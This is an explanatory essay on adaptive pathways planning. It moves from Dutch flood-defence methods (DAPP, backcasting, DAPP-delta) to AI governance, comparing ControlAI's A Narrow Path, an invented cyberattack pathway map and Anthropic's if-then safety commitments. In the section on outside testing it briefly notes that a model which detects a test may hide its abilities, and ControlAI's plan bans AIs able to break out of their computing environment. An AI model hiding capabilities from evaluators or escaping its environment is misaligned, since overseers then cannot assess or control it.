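Switching is a harder problem because of lock-in. Enabling actions help, but only for options the planners have thought of. Planners who never consider a very different future may close it off through decisions that look like routine maintenance.

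### The cost of keeping a route open

With the independent milestones above, a second route is worth keeping if:

q × 0.22 × V > K

Here V is the value of reaching the goal minus the cost of carrying out the second route, and K is the cost of keeping that route available. Suppose V is €500 million and K is €60 million. If the city is certain to notice and switch in time, the second route is worth €110 million, well above K. If q is only 50%, the route is worth €55 million, which is less than K, so the city should not pay to keep it available.

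K can include losses that don't appear in a budget. If the city divides its engineers and political effort between two routes, it may do both badly. If the chance of reaching each milestone fell from 80% to below about 71% on both routes, the city would be less likely to succeed with two routes than with one route at 80%.

DAPP reduces this danger because planners normally carry out one route and only preserve the others. Reserving a strip of land, for example, takes little attention. This is less true of options that need years of research before they exist, such as new crops.

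There is little evidence on whether flexibility is usually worth its cost. Of the 238 papers that Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed, 36 evaluated pathways with quantitative methods, and only five of those used real options analysis, which estimates the monetary value of flexibility. They acknowledge that economists still need better ways to value flexibility and to count the cost of lock-in and abandoned assets. Planners should therefore be most cautious about assuming that flexibility is usually worth its cost.

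### What planners learn by working backwards

Backward reasoning is still useful because it is the most direct way to find the steps that cannot be skipped. If the city works back from both the barrier and the move inland and finds that each needs the same two approvals, a map cannot protect it against the refusal of either one. With an 80% chance for each approval, the chance of getting both is 64%, and adding alternative routes after that point cannot raise the plan's chance of success above 64%. The city should therefore put its effort into the approvals first.

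Working backwards also shows which steps in the whole sequence have to start early, including steps that nobody would otherwise think about for decades. The lead-time rule shows this only for the next policy on a pathway.

Another benefit is direction. DAPP normally holds the objective fixed and extends the present policy, which is why critics associate it with small steps. Van der Voorn, Quist and Loorbach (2026), in *Advancing backcasting for transformative water management*, argue that planners who only improve the existing system may reinforce its problems and limit what they can do later. They want planners to start from a picture of a fundamentally different system so that small steps build towards it, which they call "directionality".

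Haasnoot and her co-authors largely agree. In their experience, stress-testing the present system provides only a "push", and planners also need the "pull" of an attractive alternative. They also suggest that planners working towards a desired future should ask which current activities have to stop. A planner looking for the next measure to add could easily miss that question.

Planners who use DAPP can revise their targets, but they still have to work backwards from a new target to find out what it requires.

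### DAPP-delta

A recent extension of DAPP combines the two directions. Ten Harmsen van der Beek, de Winter and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying transformative decisions*, call it DAPP-Δ, or DAPP-delta, where the Δ represents fundamental decisions such as changing objectives or land use. Some of them also explain it for Dutch water managers in an article written with staff of Rijkswaterstaat and the Delta commissioner: de Winter, ten Harmsen van der Beek and colleagues (2025), *Inzicht in de beste adaptatiebeslissingen door verbinden korte en lange termijn* ("Insight into the best adaptation decisions by connecting the short and long term"). The method has three steps:

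1. Look forward. The planners explore pathways as in ordinary DAPP, allowing for sea-level rise, economic change and ageing infrastructure.
2. Look back. They select a wide range of future layouts for the region, each with fundamental changes to its water system and land use. For each one, they work out what has to happen, in what order, and how long it would take. The result is an implementation path with a minimum duration.
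3. Compare. They lay the two sets of paths side by side to see where they support or block each other. This identifies the pivotal decisions, which determine what futures remain possible.

The implementation path in the second step is a backward chain, but the planners draw several such paths and use them to test decisions they face now, without committing to any of the futures.

The researchers applied the method to the south-west of the Netherlands. Much of the region's water infrastructure belongs to the Delta Works, a system of dams and barriers built from the late 1950s onwards, and will need replacing or renovating in the coming decades. The study covered the Maeslant barrier, the Eastern Scheldt storm-surge barrier, and the Krammer and Volkerak locks.

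Backcasting showed that the choice of how much shipping the Volkerak locks should handle is connected to the future of the Maeslant barrier, though the two had seemed unrelated when looking forward. In several of the envisioned futures, the government closes the Nieuwe Waterweg, the channel between Rotterdam and the sea where the Maeslant barrier stands. The river water then has to reach the sea by a southern route, which affects the locks.

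Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers renovate the locks in 2035 to last another 80 years, but the government closes the channel in 2080 and the new flow requires different locks. The renovated locks would still have 35 years of use left, so about 44% of the investment would be lost. If the engineers had known in 2035 that the channel might close, they might have chosen a design that was easier to change, or a shorter-lived renovation.

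De Winter and colleagues found that renovation decisions come before climate adaptation decisions and can strongly influence which futures remain possible. The most important decision therefore sometimes gets less attention than others. Ten Harmsen van der Beek and colleagues conclude that planners need to analyse several changes together, because ageing structures, the economy and the sea jointly determine what a region invests in.

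These results are useful, but they come from an illustrative case by the method's own developers. The developers acknowledge that ordinary pathways planning can identify fundamental choices and that others already practise backcasting. Their contribution is comparing the two. They tried this comparison in workshops in 2024 and 2025 with participants including national and regional authorities. The future that participants initially considered most desirable conflicted with the most obvious solutions to short-term problems. De Winter and colleagues report that this gave participants new insights, but not that anyone changed an investment.

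The method also depends on which futures the planners choose to work back from. If nobody had imagined closing the Nieuwe Waterweg, the work on the locks would have looked like an ordinary renovation.

### Adding switches to backcasting

Researchers who started from backcasting have also combined it with adaptive methods. In *Combining backcasting and adaptive management for climate adaptation in coastal regions*, Van der Voorn, Pahl-Wostl and Quist (2012) joined it to adaptive management, in which managers learn from the results of each policy in a repeating cycle of assessment, policy formulation, implementation and monitoring. They thought each method supplied what the other lacked, since backcasting gives managers a distant goal and adaptive management lets them adjust on the way to it.

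Their method has five steps, which planners can repeat: define the problem, develop a vision, set goals, work back from them, and evaluate and monitor. In the first step, participants build scenarios around the two driving forces they consider most important and uncertain. In working back from the goals, they look for a strategy that performs reasonably well in all the scenarios. The researchers examined how well the method applied to the preparation of a water management strategy for the Breede-Overberg area of South Africa. The paper also forms a chapter of van der Voorn's 2023 thesis, *Backcasting for Transformative Water Management*.

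The 2012 method relies heavily on participants agreeing on a common vision despite their different goals and worldviews, which they may not manage under deep uncertainty. DAPP-delta requires less agreement, because farmers and port companies can each propose their own preferred future and see which of today's decisions would rule it out.

*Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning using 10 cases* (Van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues, 2023) compares the inputs, process, results and impact of ten studies from Africa, Europe and North America that used backcasting or similar methods for climate adaptation. Among other things, it recommends adding better models, ways to switch between pathways, and pathways that combine adaptation with cuts in emissions. It also calls for more participation by marginal groups and more help for decision makers in using the results.

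In 2026, van der Voorn and colleagues turned such lessons into nine principles. One is that a backcasting study should include tipping points, so that planners can change course. They also found that the 2012 method did not connect short-term steps closely enough to the long-term change it was meant to produce.

Backcasting researchers have thus borrowed tipping points and switching from DAPP, while the developers of DAPP have borrowed desired futures from backcasting. The two groups started from different points and arrived at similar combinations, which is some reason to think both parts are needed. This is not evidence that the combination leads to better decisions, and according to the 2026 paper, applications and evaluations have been limited so far.

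The same paper lists three weaknesses of backcasting: too little ambition or too much opposition, poor execution by people without the right expertise, and neglect of marginal groups together with a shortage of resources. It mostly recommends training and involving more people. That could improve execution, but opposition to an ambitious vision is sometimes a sign that the vision is wrong, and planners who treat all opposition as an obstacle miss one of the few early warnings they are likely to get.

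### When a single chain is the right plan

Haasnoot and colleagues describe guidance documents for the Asian Development Bank and UNESCO that tell planners to use a matrix of uncertainty and impact to check whether they need a map at all. If there is little uncertainty but planners need several measures, they can use DAPP simply to put the measures in order, as was done in the Philippines.

The five premises suggest a fuller test. A single chain is the better plan if the answer to any of these questions is no:

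1. Is there a serious chance that the preferred route will fail?
2. Does another route reach the goal without depending on the same uncertain steps?
3. Would planners learn of the failure early enough to use that other route?
4. Would it still be open by then?
5. Is the expected gain larger than the cost of keeping it open, including any harm to the preferred route?

The last question covers cases where commitment matters more than flexibility. In the city's example, adding an independent second route raises the chance of success from 33% to 55%. Raising the chance of each milestone on the first route from 80% to about 89% would have the same effect. If contractors, shipping companies and landowners hold back because they suspect the city will change its mind, a binding promise to build the barrier might raise the chances that much, and a published list of conditions for abandoning it might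 lower them. Commitment can also matter when rivals are watching for signs that a planner will give way.

A promise of this kind makes people more likely to finish the route, whether or not the route leads to a safe city. It is therefore only worth making if the barrier would still be useful in most of the futures the city can foresee.

The answers can also differ between parts of a plan. If the barrier and the move inland both need the same survey and approvals, the city can treat those first steps as a chain, with a fixed date and one person responsible for each. It needs a map from the point where the two routes separate.

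## An AI roadmap redrawn as a pathway map

No finished DAPP study of AI policy appears to exist. A few people have proposed using DAPP or related methods for AI, mostly in blog posts, and some researchers recommend adaptive rules for AI without working out any pathways. An example therefore has to be built from scratch, with many invented numbers.

### Proposals so far

The blog posts describe models that nobody seems to have built. One idea is a simulation in which governments, AI companies, users and campaign groups each follow their own rules. Analysts would run it through tens of thousands of futures and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. A 2026 proposal that mentions DAPP suggests an open-source model that think tanks could adapt to their own plans, or a consultancy that would adapt it for them and deliver pathway maps and lists of signposts. Its author concedes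 that if many think tanks relied on the same model, they might all overlook the same things.

Robert Lempert, who helped develop robust decision making, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that experts who rely on predictions in periods of rapid change like this one can lose the public's trust and contribute to bad decisions. He recommends using several models, continuing to learn, and working out robust policies together with the people affected. He is writing about 75 years of growth in human activity and its effects on the planet, and does not apply the argument to AI.

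*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes AI as deeply uncertain because new abilities can appear suddenly and a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. The paper examines four sets of rules: a voluntary American risk framework, China's interim measures on generative AI, an American executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and the EU's AI Act. Governments can revise all of these, but none specifies what information would lead to a revision. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a type of system to its high-risk list.

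Kolt and his co-authors don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules written to cover every contingency have inherent limits. That is true, but a trigger only has to cover one, so the EU could name a few findings that would reopen its list and leave the rest to judgement.

In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) wants public bodies to set "if-then" triggers in advance, so that stricter access controls or a suspension start automatically when certain abilities or incidents appear. He also wants them to review their arrangements every three or six months and choose rules that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. He gives no trigger values, does not arrange the controls in a sequence, and has not tested the framework.

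### The chain in *A Narrow Path*

Published AI roadmaps usually look more like backward chains. A good example is *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Its authors assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction, and ask what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years. They arrive at three phases:

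- Phase 0, Safety: countries immediately adopt laws and set up institutions that prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
- Phase 1, Stability: an international system keeps those measures from collapsing under rivalry between countries or because of rogue developers.
- Phase 2, Flourishing: scientists learn to measure intelligence and to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

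ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, called the 20 years a "forcing function" in the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. A planner who has to say whether a set of measures would hold for that long can't settle for measures that only help a little. Miotti compared the exercise, a strict form of backcasting, to working out a mathematical proof. He expected superintelligence within 3 to 15 years, so on the shorter estimate Phase 0 would have to be working by 2027.

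Each link in the chain depends on an assumption:

| Link | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Ban AIs that improve other AIs | Inspectors can tell forbidden help from ordinary use |
| Ban AIs that can break out of their computing environment | Developers can find this ability and remove it |
| Ban AIs whose abilities have no known bounds | Developers can show before release what a model cannot do |
| License large training runs | Computing power is a good guide to how dangerous a model is |
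| Set up an international agency | Rival governments gain more by staying in than by leaving |
| Develop a science of safe AI | Twenty years is long enough |

The ban on AIs improving AIs already faced a problem when Miotti gave the interview because, as he acknowledged, companies were using their models to speed up their own engineers. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, so a government that adopted the ban today would have to stop an established practice. ControlAI tried to narrow the ban to "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. That exempts much ordinary software but very little modern AI, since chatbots like ChatGPT are found systems.

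The requirement for known bounds has a different problem. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that a developer can be fairly confident about a narrow system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He thinks developers could bound general systems too, but said nobody had done it yet and that it would take a better understanding of how they work. The plan leaves much of that understanding to Phase 2. Until then, the requirement would in practice ban most general-purpose models above whatever level of danger the regulator chose. ControlAI might accept that, but it is a much larger demand than a safety document.

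Miotti also conceded that computing power is only a proxy. Developers have found ways to get much better models from the same amount of training, and a model can perform better if it uses more computing power when answering. He therefore wants several safeguards at once.

International compliance may be needed earlier than the plan's order implies. Phase 1 is meant to keep countries from abandoning the rules, but a 20-year halt requires the major AI powers to comply from the start. A country that depends on imported chips has a reason to stay in a treaty, but that reason weakens once it can make its own.

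The plan does have some fallbacks. The Phase 0 conditions overlap, so one may catch what another misses, and in an emergency the authorities could call on a cloud provider or developer to shut a model down. Miotti also said that if powerful AI spread widely, much more invasive surveillance might be the only way to keep the world stable and might still be worth it, though he would much prefer to prevent the spread. These are extra defences along the same route. ControlAI's own summary doesn't include a second route in case the major powers refuse to sign.

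Newer proposals differ in how much they allow for this. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That plan, too, is organised around a date. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that is closer to a pathway, because a pause would depend on what auditors find. Developers could train models above a set amount of computing power only under strict oversight, and a network of national safety institutes could pause the work if auditors found the risks unacceptable.

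### A target for cyberattacks

The example's objective is to keep serious AI-enabled cyberattacks on essential services below a stated level. This is much narrower than preventing extinction, and failures are easier to observe. The example assumes that attacks by people using AI agents have recently become more common. The attackers combine automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. Their methods are old, and good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks.

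A planner can't find a tipping point for this objective as it stands. She first has to define "serious", for example as an attack that cuts off water, electricity, hospital treatment or payments for at least 100,000 people for a day. She also needs a level, such as an average of two attacks a year. (All these values are invented.)

"AI-enabled" is harder to define. If it covers any attack in which AI was used, nearly every attack will soon qualify, including those that would have happened anyway. If it covers only attacks that could not have succeeded without AI, few of the assumed attacks would count, because the methods are old. Investigators would also have to judge what the attackers could have done on their own. It is simpler to drop the word from the target and count all serious attacks, since losing water is presumably just as bad for residents whether or not the attackers used AI.

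Even then, the yearly count is a poor signpost. If attacks occur independently at an average of two a year, there is a 32% chance of three or more in a given year. If the average has doubled to four, there is still a 24% chance of two or fewer. The government therefore has to watch conditions that change before the number of attacks does.

### Four policies

The example has four policies. Company safeguards include training models to refuse harmful requests and closing attackers' accounts. Required outside testing means independent experts examine a model before its release. With staged access, a company gives its strongest model first to the people who defend important systems, so they can find and fix weaknesses before everyone else gets the model. The last is an international limit on the computing power developers may use to train a model.

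An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. The lead time for testing comes from Keep the Future Human's *Appendix B*, which gives the United States about a year to introduce oversight and licensing of large training runs. The other lead times are invented.

| Policy | Fails when | Signpost | Lead time | Enabling action | Possible successors |
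|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safeguards | Too many attackers use models outside the companies' control | Share of attacks that involve open-weight models or resold access | 3 months (invented) | Agree how companies and investigators share evidence | Outside testing, staged access |
| Required outside testing | Testers miss dangerous abilities, or nobody acts on their findings | Dangerous abilities that come to light only after release | 12 months | Train testers and draft the law | Staged access, training limits |
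| Staged access | Open-weight models catch up before defenders can patch | How far open-weight models lag, and how long patching takes | 6 months (invented) | Vet the defenders and pay for faster patching | Training limits |
| Agreed training limits | Models below the limit can support serious attacks, or a major country leaves | Cyber abilities of the best model below the limit | 36 months (invented) | Track advanced chips and develop ways to verify their use | A lower limit, limits on running models |

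### When company safeguards stop being enough

Suppose N serious attacks a year would succeed if companies had no safeguards. A share u of them use models outside the companies' control, and safeguards stop a share s of the rest. The number that succeed is then:

N × [u + (1 − u)(1 − s)]

If safeguards stop 90% of the attacks they apply to (an invented figure), the policy misses the target of two attacks a year when u passes these values:

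| Attacks a year without safeguards (invented) | Share using uncontrolled models at the tipping point |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 12 | 7% |

The tipping point depends heavily on how well the essential services defend themselves. If water companies and hospitals improve their security enough to cut N from six to three, company safeguards remain adequate until almost two thirds of attackers use uncontrolled models. If good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks, as the example assumes, better security may well be the cheapest measure. It isn't one of the four policies because they are all rules about AI, but a planner who started from the objective would probably have listed it first.

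Some attackers in the example already use open models or resold access, so u is above zero, but officials need to know how large it is. Investigators can't always tell which model an attacker used. The share may also rise because the safeguards work, since attackers can switch to open-weight models when a company closes their accounts.

### Why testing needs another policy

Outside testing doesn't stop any attacks by itself, so a planner who assessed the four policies one at a time would discard it, much as she might discard the medium-sized ships on the Waas. It becomes useful when someone acts on the results, for instance under a rule like Xavier's that automatically restricts access to any model with certain abilities. Without tests, a government wouldn't know which models to restrict.

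Testers will also miss some of a model's abilities. Miotti pointed out that people still discover new ones as much as a year after a model's release. Some of these come from better tools or instructions that did not exist during testing. A model that detects a test may also hide what it can do. A government could test models again after release, but it can't recall an open-weight model that fails.

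The treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would require audits of companies' models, information security and governance. The security audits matter for staged access because defenders lose their head start if someone steals a model.

### How long a head start lasts

Staged access works as long as defenders can repair the weaknesses a model reveals before attackers have an equally good model. As an example with invented figures, suppose open-weight models are nine months behind the strongest restricted ones, the lag is shrinking by two months a year, and essential services take six months to patch their systems. The policy will reach its sell-by date in a year and a half, when the lag falls to six months. If the services cut their patching time to four months, staged access will last two and a half years.

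Attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models if they can get access to the restricted model. If they can buy resold accounts after three months, a six-month patching time is too long, however far behind the open-weight models are. Companies therefore need to check who uses a restricted model, not just who signed up for it.

### Why a training limit expires

Keep the Future Human uses a limit of 10^27 FLOP as its example, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Suppose that training a model able to carry out a serious attack on a well-defended service takes 10^28 FLOP today, so that the limit rules it out. If better methods halve the required computing power every h months, the limit stops ruling it out after:

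h × log₂(10^28 / 10^27) ≈ 3.3 × h months

With a halving time of 12 months, that is 40 months. With a halving time of 6 months, it is 20 months, before a treaty with a three-year lead time would take effect. (The 10^28 figure and both halving times are invented.) Lowering the limit tenfold would add another 40 or 20 months but would also bring more developers under the rules.

*Appendix B* addresses part of this problem by also capping the computing power used to run a model at 10^20 FLOP per second. To start sooner than a treaty would allow, the US government would first ask companies to stop all training above the limit and press other countries to do the same.

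A limit on new training does not affect models that already exist, including the cheap open ones that attackers in the example use. For this objective, it can only prevent attacks worse than today's. A government worried mainly about today's attacks would have little reason to negotiate such a treaty, although the treaty is close to the centre of ControlAI's plan.

### Routes through the map

On the Dutch maps, a new policy often replaces the old one. Here, most of the policies add to one another, because companies would keep their safeguards after testing began. Three routes seem worth drawing:

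1. Company safeguards, then outside testing together with staged access, then training limits if the head start becomes too short.
2. Company safeguards, then staged access that companies arrange voluntarily, with testing and limits only if that fails.
3. Company safeguards, then training limits as soon as governments can agree on them.

An AI company might prefer the second route, and someone who expects much more dangerous models soon might prefer the third. All three routes would benefit from faster patching and better evidence about which models attackers use, so their supporters could agree on those measures now. The routes diverge when the government decides whether to make testing compulsory.

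The planner can't draw this map as neatly as the one for the IJsselmeer, where centimetres of lake level served as a common unit for supply and demand. Company safeguards depend on a share of attacks, staged access on a difference between two periods, and training limits on computing power. No single axis fits all three, so she has to turn each tipping point into dates for each scenario:

| Policy (all values invented) | Slower progress | Faster progress |
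|---|---|---|
| Staged access, patching takes 6 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Staged access, patching takes 4 months | 30 months | 10 months |
| Training limit of 10^27 FLOP | 40 months | 20 months |

In the slower scenario, the lag shrinks by two months a year and the required computing power halves every 12 months. In the faster one, the lag shrinks by six months a year and the required computing power halves every six months. The planner would have to redraw the map whenever these estimates changed. The Dutch avoided this work by separating conditions from dates.

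Publishing a model's parameters is the clearest case of lock-in. People can copy them without limit and remove the safeguards, and no later policy can undo this. Once an open-weight model can support a serious attack, it is too late for staged access or a training limit to help with attacks of that kind. Miotti's warning about surveillance amounts to a switching cost, because if a dangerous model has spread to every country, controlling its use is far more intrusive than controlling its release would have been.

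The map should therefore include a decision point before each publication of a highly capable model. The government could ask the developer to wait until essential services have patched the weaknesses that the model can find. Waiting would also keep the model from defenders and researchers, who use open-weight models too. A developer in another country may publish a similar model in the meantime, and the delay would then gain only a few weeks or months.

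### The first year

A government following *A Narrow Path* would start on all of Phase 0 at once. It would set up a regulator, prohibit dangerous kinds of AI and license large training runs, while its diplomats started work on an international agreement to sustain the system. A ControlAI brief for governments describes such a regulator, with three tiers of licence and bans on abilities such as unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement.

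A government using the cyber map would spend the first year mostly on preparation. It would pay for faster patching, choose the defenders who get early access to new models, and begin recording how far open-weight models lag. It would also pass a testing law, because the law would take a year to have an effect. To prepare for training limits, it would track advanced chips and develop ways to verify how people use them, but it would not impose limits yet.

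Both plans require officials who understand the strongest models, legal powers over their developers, and knowledge of where the advanced chips are. A government undecided between the plans could start with these. The main difference is that the chain prohibits certain AIs now, while a planner using the map waits for a signpost before restricting training. The chain also leaves out patching, which does nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence.

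This difference comes mostly from the objectives. A country that suffers three serious cyberattacks in a year can conclude that its policy has failed and adopt another. If ControlAI is right about superintelligence, nobody could change policy after the first failure. Kolt et al. make a related point about pandemics. Border closures are easiest to justify early, when there is the least information, because they may no longer work later. For a danger of that kind, a planner has good reason to act well before any signpost gives a clear reading.

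It would also be hard to draw a pathway map for ControlAI's own objective. The tipping point would be the level of ability beyond which people can no longer control an AI, and nobody knows where that is. Miotti himself complains that there is no way to measure intelligence. The plan is therefore to stop well short of that level, which makes it a static robust plan in the sense used earlier.

ControlAI could still borrow one thing from DAPP by deciding in advance what governments should do if the major powers have not signed by a given year. Governments might settle for the conditional treaty, or for national licensing with a limit that other countries could join later. ControlAI may worry that publishing a fallback would weaken the pressure to sign. But if the plan's shorter estimate is right, there would be very little time to devise one after negotiations failed.

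### New information and new labels

Much of the cyber map consists of existing ideas under other names. Some AI companies already promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain ability, and calling that ability a trigger changes nothing. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", which means creating the option to hold back AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. In DAPP terms this is an enabling action, though the paper arrives at it without a map.

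The new information comes from asking when each policy would fail. Advocates of a training limit tend to discuss how to get one, but the calculation above shows that even a successful limit may last only a few years unless governments keep lowering it. Working out the failure conditions also showed that better security at essential services prolongs two of the policies. It raises the share of uncontrolled attacks that company safeguards can tolerate, and faster patching keeps staged access working for longer. That conclusion doesn't depend on the invented values, although the size of the benefit does.

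A planner could have reached these results with the formulas alone. Drawing the routes mainly helps clarify the order of the steps. For example, it shows that once a model is published, access to its abilities can no longer be staged. With only four policies, a careful reader might see that without a diagram.

Outside testing remains the weakest part of the map. "Testers miss dangerous abilities" describes a kind of failure but sets no threshold for when the policy has failed. One missed ability a year might be tolerable if it only helps attackers write better fraudulent emails, but even one might be too many if it lets them shut down a power grid. A government can pass a testing law without setting a threshold, which may be politically easier, but its officials would then have no agreed point at which to conclude that testing is no longer enough.

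## If-then safety commitments at AI companies

An if-then commitment is a promise to have specified safeguards in place if an AI model reaches a specified capability. Several AI companies have made such promises since 2023, and they are the closest thing in AI to a trial of triggers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has the longest record. It has acted on one of its thresholds, rewritten others, and dropped its promise to pause if safeguards are not ready.

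### How the scheme works

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains the scheme using the risk that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, allowing many more people to make them.

The developer first names a "tripwire" capability, in this case the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model can do that, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should neither release nor store the model until it can. Karnofsky expects this to mean pausing development when there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

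Nobody should run the ideal test, which would ask novices to build a weapon with the model's help. Researchers can instead give novices laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests are much simpler, such as questions about biology. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the real task, so a model that does badly is probably safe in this respect, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

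Most parts of the scheme have a counterpart in DAPP:

| If-then commitment | DAPP | Weapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability that existing safeguards can't handle | Adaptation tipping point | The model can guide a novice to a working weapon |
| Test | Signpost | Score on biology questions or laboratory tasks |
| Result that obliges the company to act | Trigger | A score suggesting that the capability is near |
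| Safeguards | Prepared action | Filters on the model's answers, protection against theft |
| Delay if the safeguards are missing | None | No release, storage or further training |

Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the company acts when the capability is near, before it is clearly present. The river-mouth city sets its trigger below its tipping point for the same reason.

The delay has no counterpart in flood planning because a city can't stop the sea while it finishes a barrier, so it has to allow for the barrier's lead time when it sets its trigger. A company that stops training halts the progress of its own models and can then take as long as it needs to build safeguards. That may be why the commitment includes no estimate of how long the safeguards take to build, although Karnofsky does suggest that companies forecast when they will reach a tripwire and staff their safety teams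 accordingly.

The scheme also lacks successor policies. If the planned safeguards prove impossible, the company has no alternative prepared and can only wait. A pathway map might have included releasing the model to a few vetted users, or asking a government for help with security. The scheme doesn't estimate the switching cost either, which for a company that pauses is mainly falling behind rivals. For his example, Karnofsky assumes that the benefits exceed the costs.

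### The thresholds of 2023 and the safeguards of 2025

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was a basic set, and ASL-3 added stricter protection against misuse and theft for more capable models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. Flood planners also postpone detailed decisions about distant decades, but Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't meet each level in time, so it had committed itself to requirements it had not yet written.

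The 2023 policy contained a rough allowance for lead time. Tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model's training could grow to six times its scale before the model reached the threshold. At hypothetical growth rates of fourfold and tenfold a year, this buffer would last a little over 15 months and about 9 months, respectively. The company's version history, Anthropic (2026), records that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions instead. The company had also finished one round of tests three days late. To avoid rushed work, the next version of the policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, which also doubled the time a new capability might go unnoticed.

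In May 2025, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for its relevant models. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic acted as a precaution because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, although it had not established that any model had passed the threshold.

This is the best evidence that a trigger can work in AI. Within two years of publishing its plan, Anthropic saw a signpost come close to its threshold and started an action it had prepared. The Dutch, Thames and New Zealand plans have no documented example of this so far. However, in the same month Anthropic amended the policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, which meant the prepared action was carried out in a somewhat reduced form.

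### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped earlier versions' description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change.

The thresholds were far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. This was foreseeable because the tests are easier than the task that matters, so they provide useful evidence about risk mainly when a model fails them.

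Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too. A trial of this kind has to be large to give a clear answer. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task without the model and 20% with it. With 50 novices in each group, researchers have less than a 30% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For an 80% chance they need about 200 in each group. (These figures are invented, and the real trial may have been designed quite differently.)

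The trial also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A clear finding that the old model gave novices dangerous help would still have been useful, because a stronger model with the same safeguards presumably would too. But a finding that the old model was harmless would not have applied to the newer ones. The delay therefore explains why Anthropic could not show that its newest models were safe, but the ambiguous results explain why it could not show that they were dangerous.

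Governments were slower to act than Anthropic had hoped. The company had expected that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to require safeguards. Policymakers turned to competitiveness and economic growth instead, and safety efforts made little progress at the US federal level. Anthropic admits that its uncertainty about the thresholds weakened its case.

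One company probably could not build the safeguards for the higher levels alone. Anthropic cites a RAND study on protecting model weights. The study's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

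A planner with a pathway map would treat this last problem as a sign that the policy can't be implemented, and would look for another route to the same objective. Anthropic's policy had no other route, so the company had to choose between pausing for an unknown period and changing the policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

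### The incentive not to declare a threshold

A further justification, according to Williams and Freund, was that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one of the higher thresholds, since reaching one would have obliged it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. Withholding that declaration would have misled the public about the risk.

The size of this incentive depends on how much the declaration costs. Suppose a company expects to lose $20 billion if outsiders later show that it ignored a threshold. If declaring that the threshold has been reached costs $1 billion, the company gains by doing so whenever it thinks the chance that this is true is above 5%. If the declaration triggers a pause that costs $10 billion, the chance has to exceed 50%. If the pause costs more than $20 billion, the company never gains by declaring. When the evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic's,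 employees can easily defend estimates between 5% and 50%, so the company could decide according to its interests even if they disagree honestly about the facts.

The record contains two episodes that fit this account. One threshold in the old policy was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who worked remotely. On 10 February 2026 the company concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. It kept only a higher one, for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The company also withdrew its promise to produce an "affirmative case", a detailed argument that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, once it reached the lower threshold. (It had, however, already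 begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, whether or not they reached the threshold.)

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the other episode, in November, when Anthropic revised the prospectus for its stock market listing. In an earlier draft, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the remaining threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because the company can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of improvement. At the time, Anthropic did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have reached the threshold.

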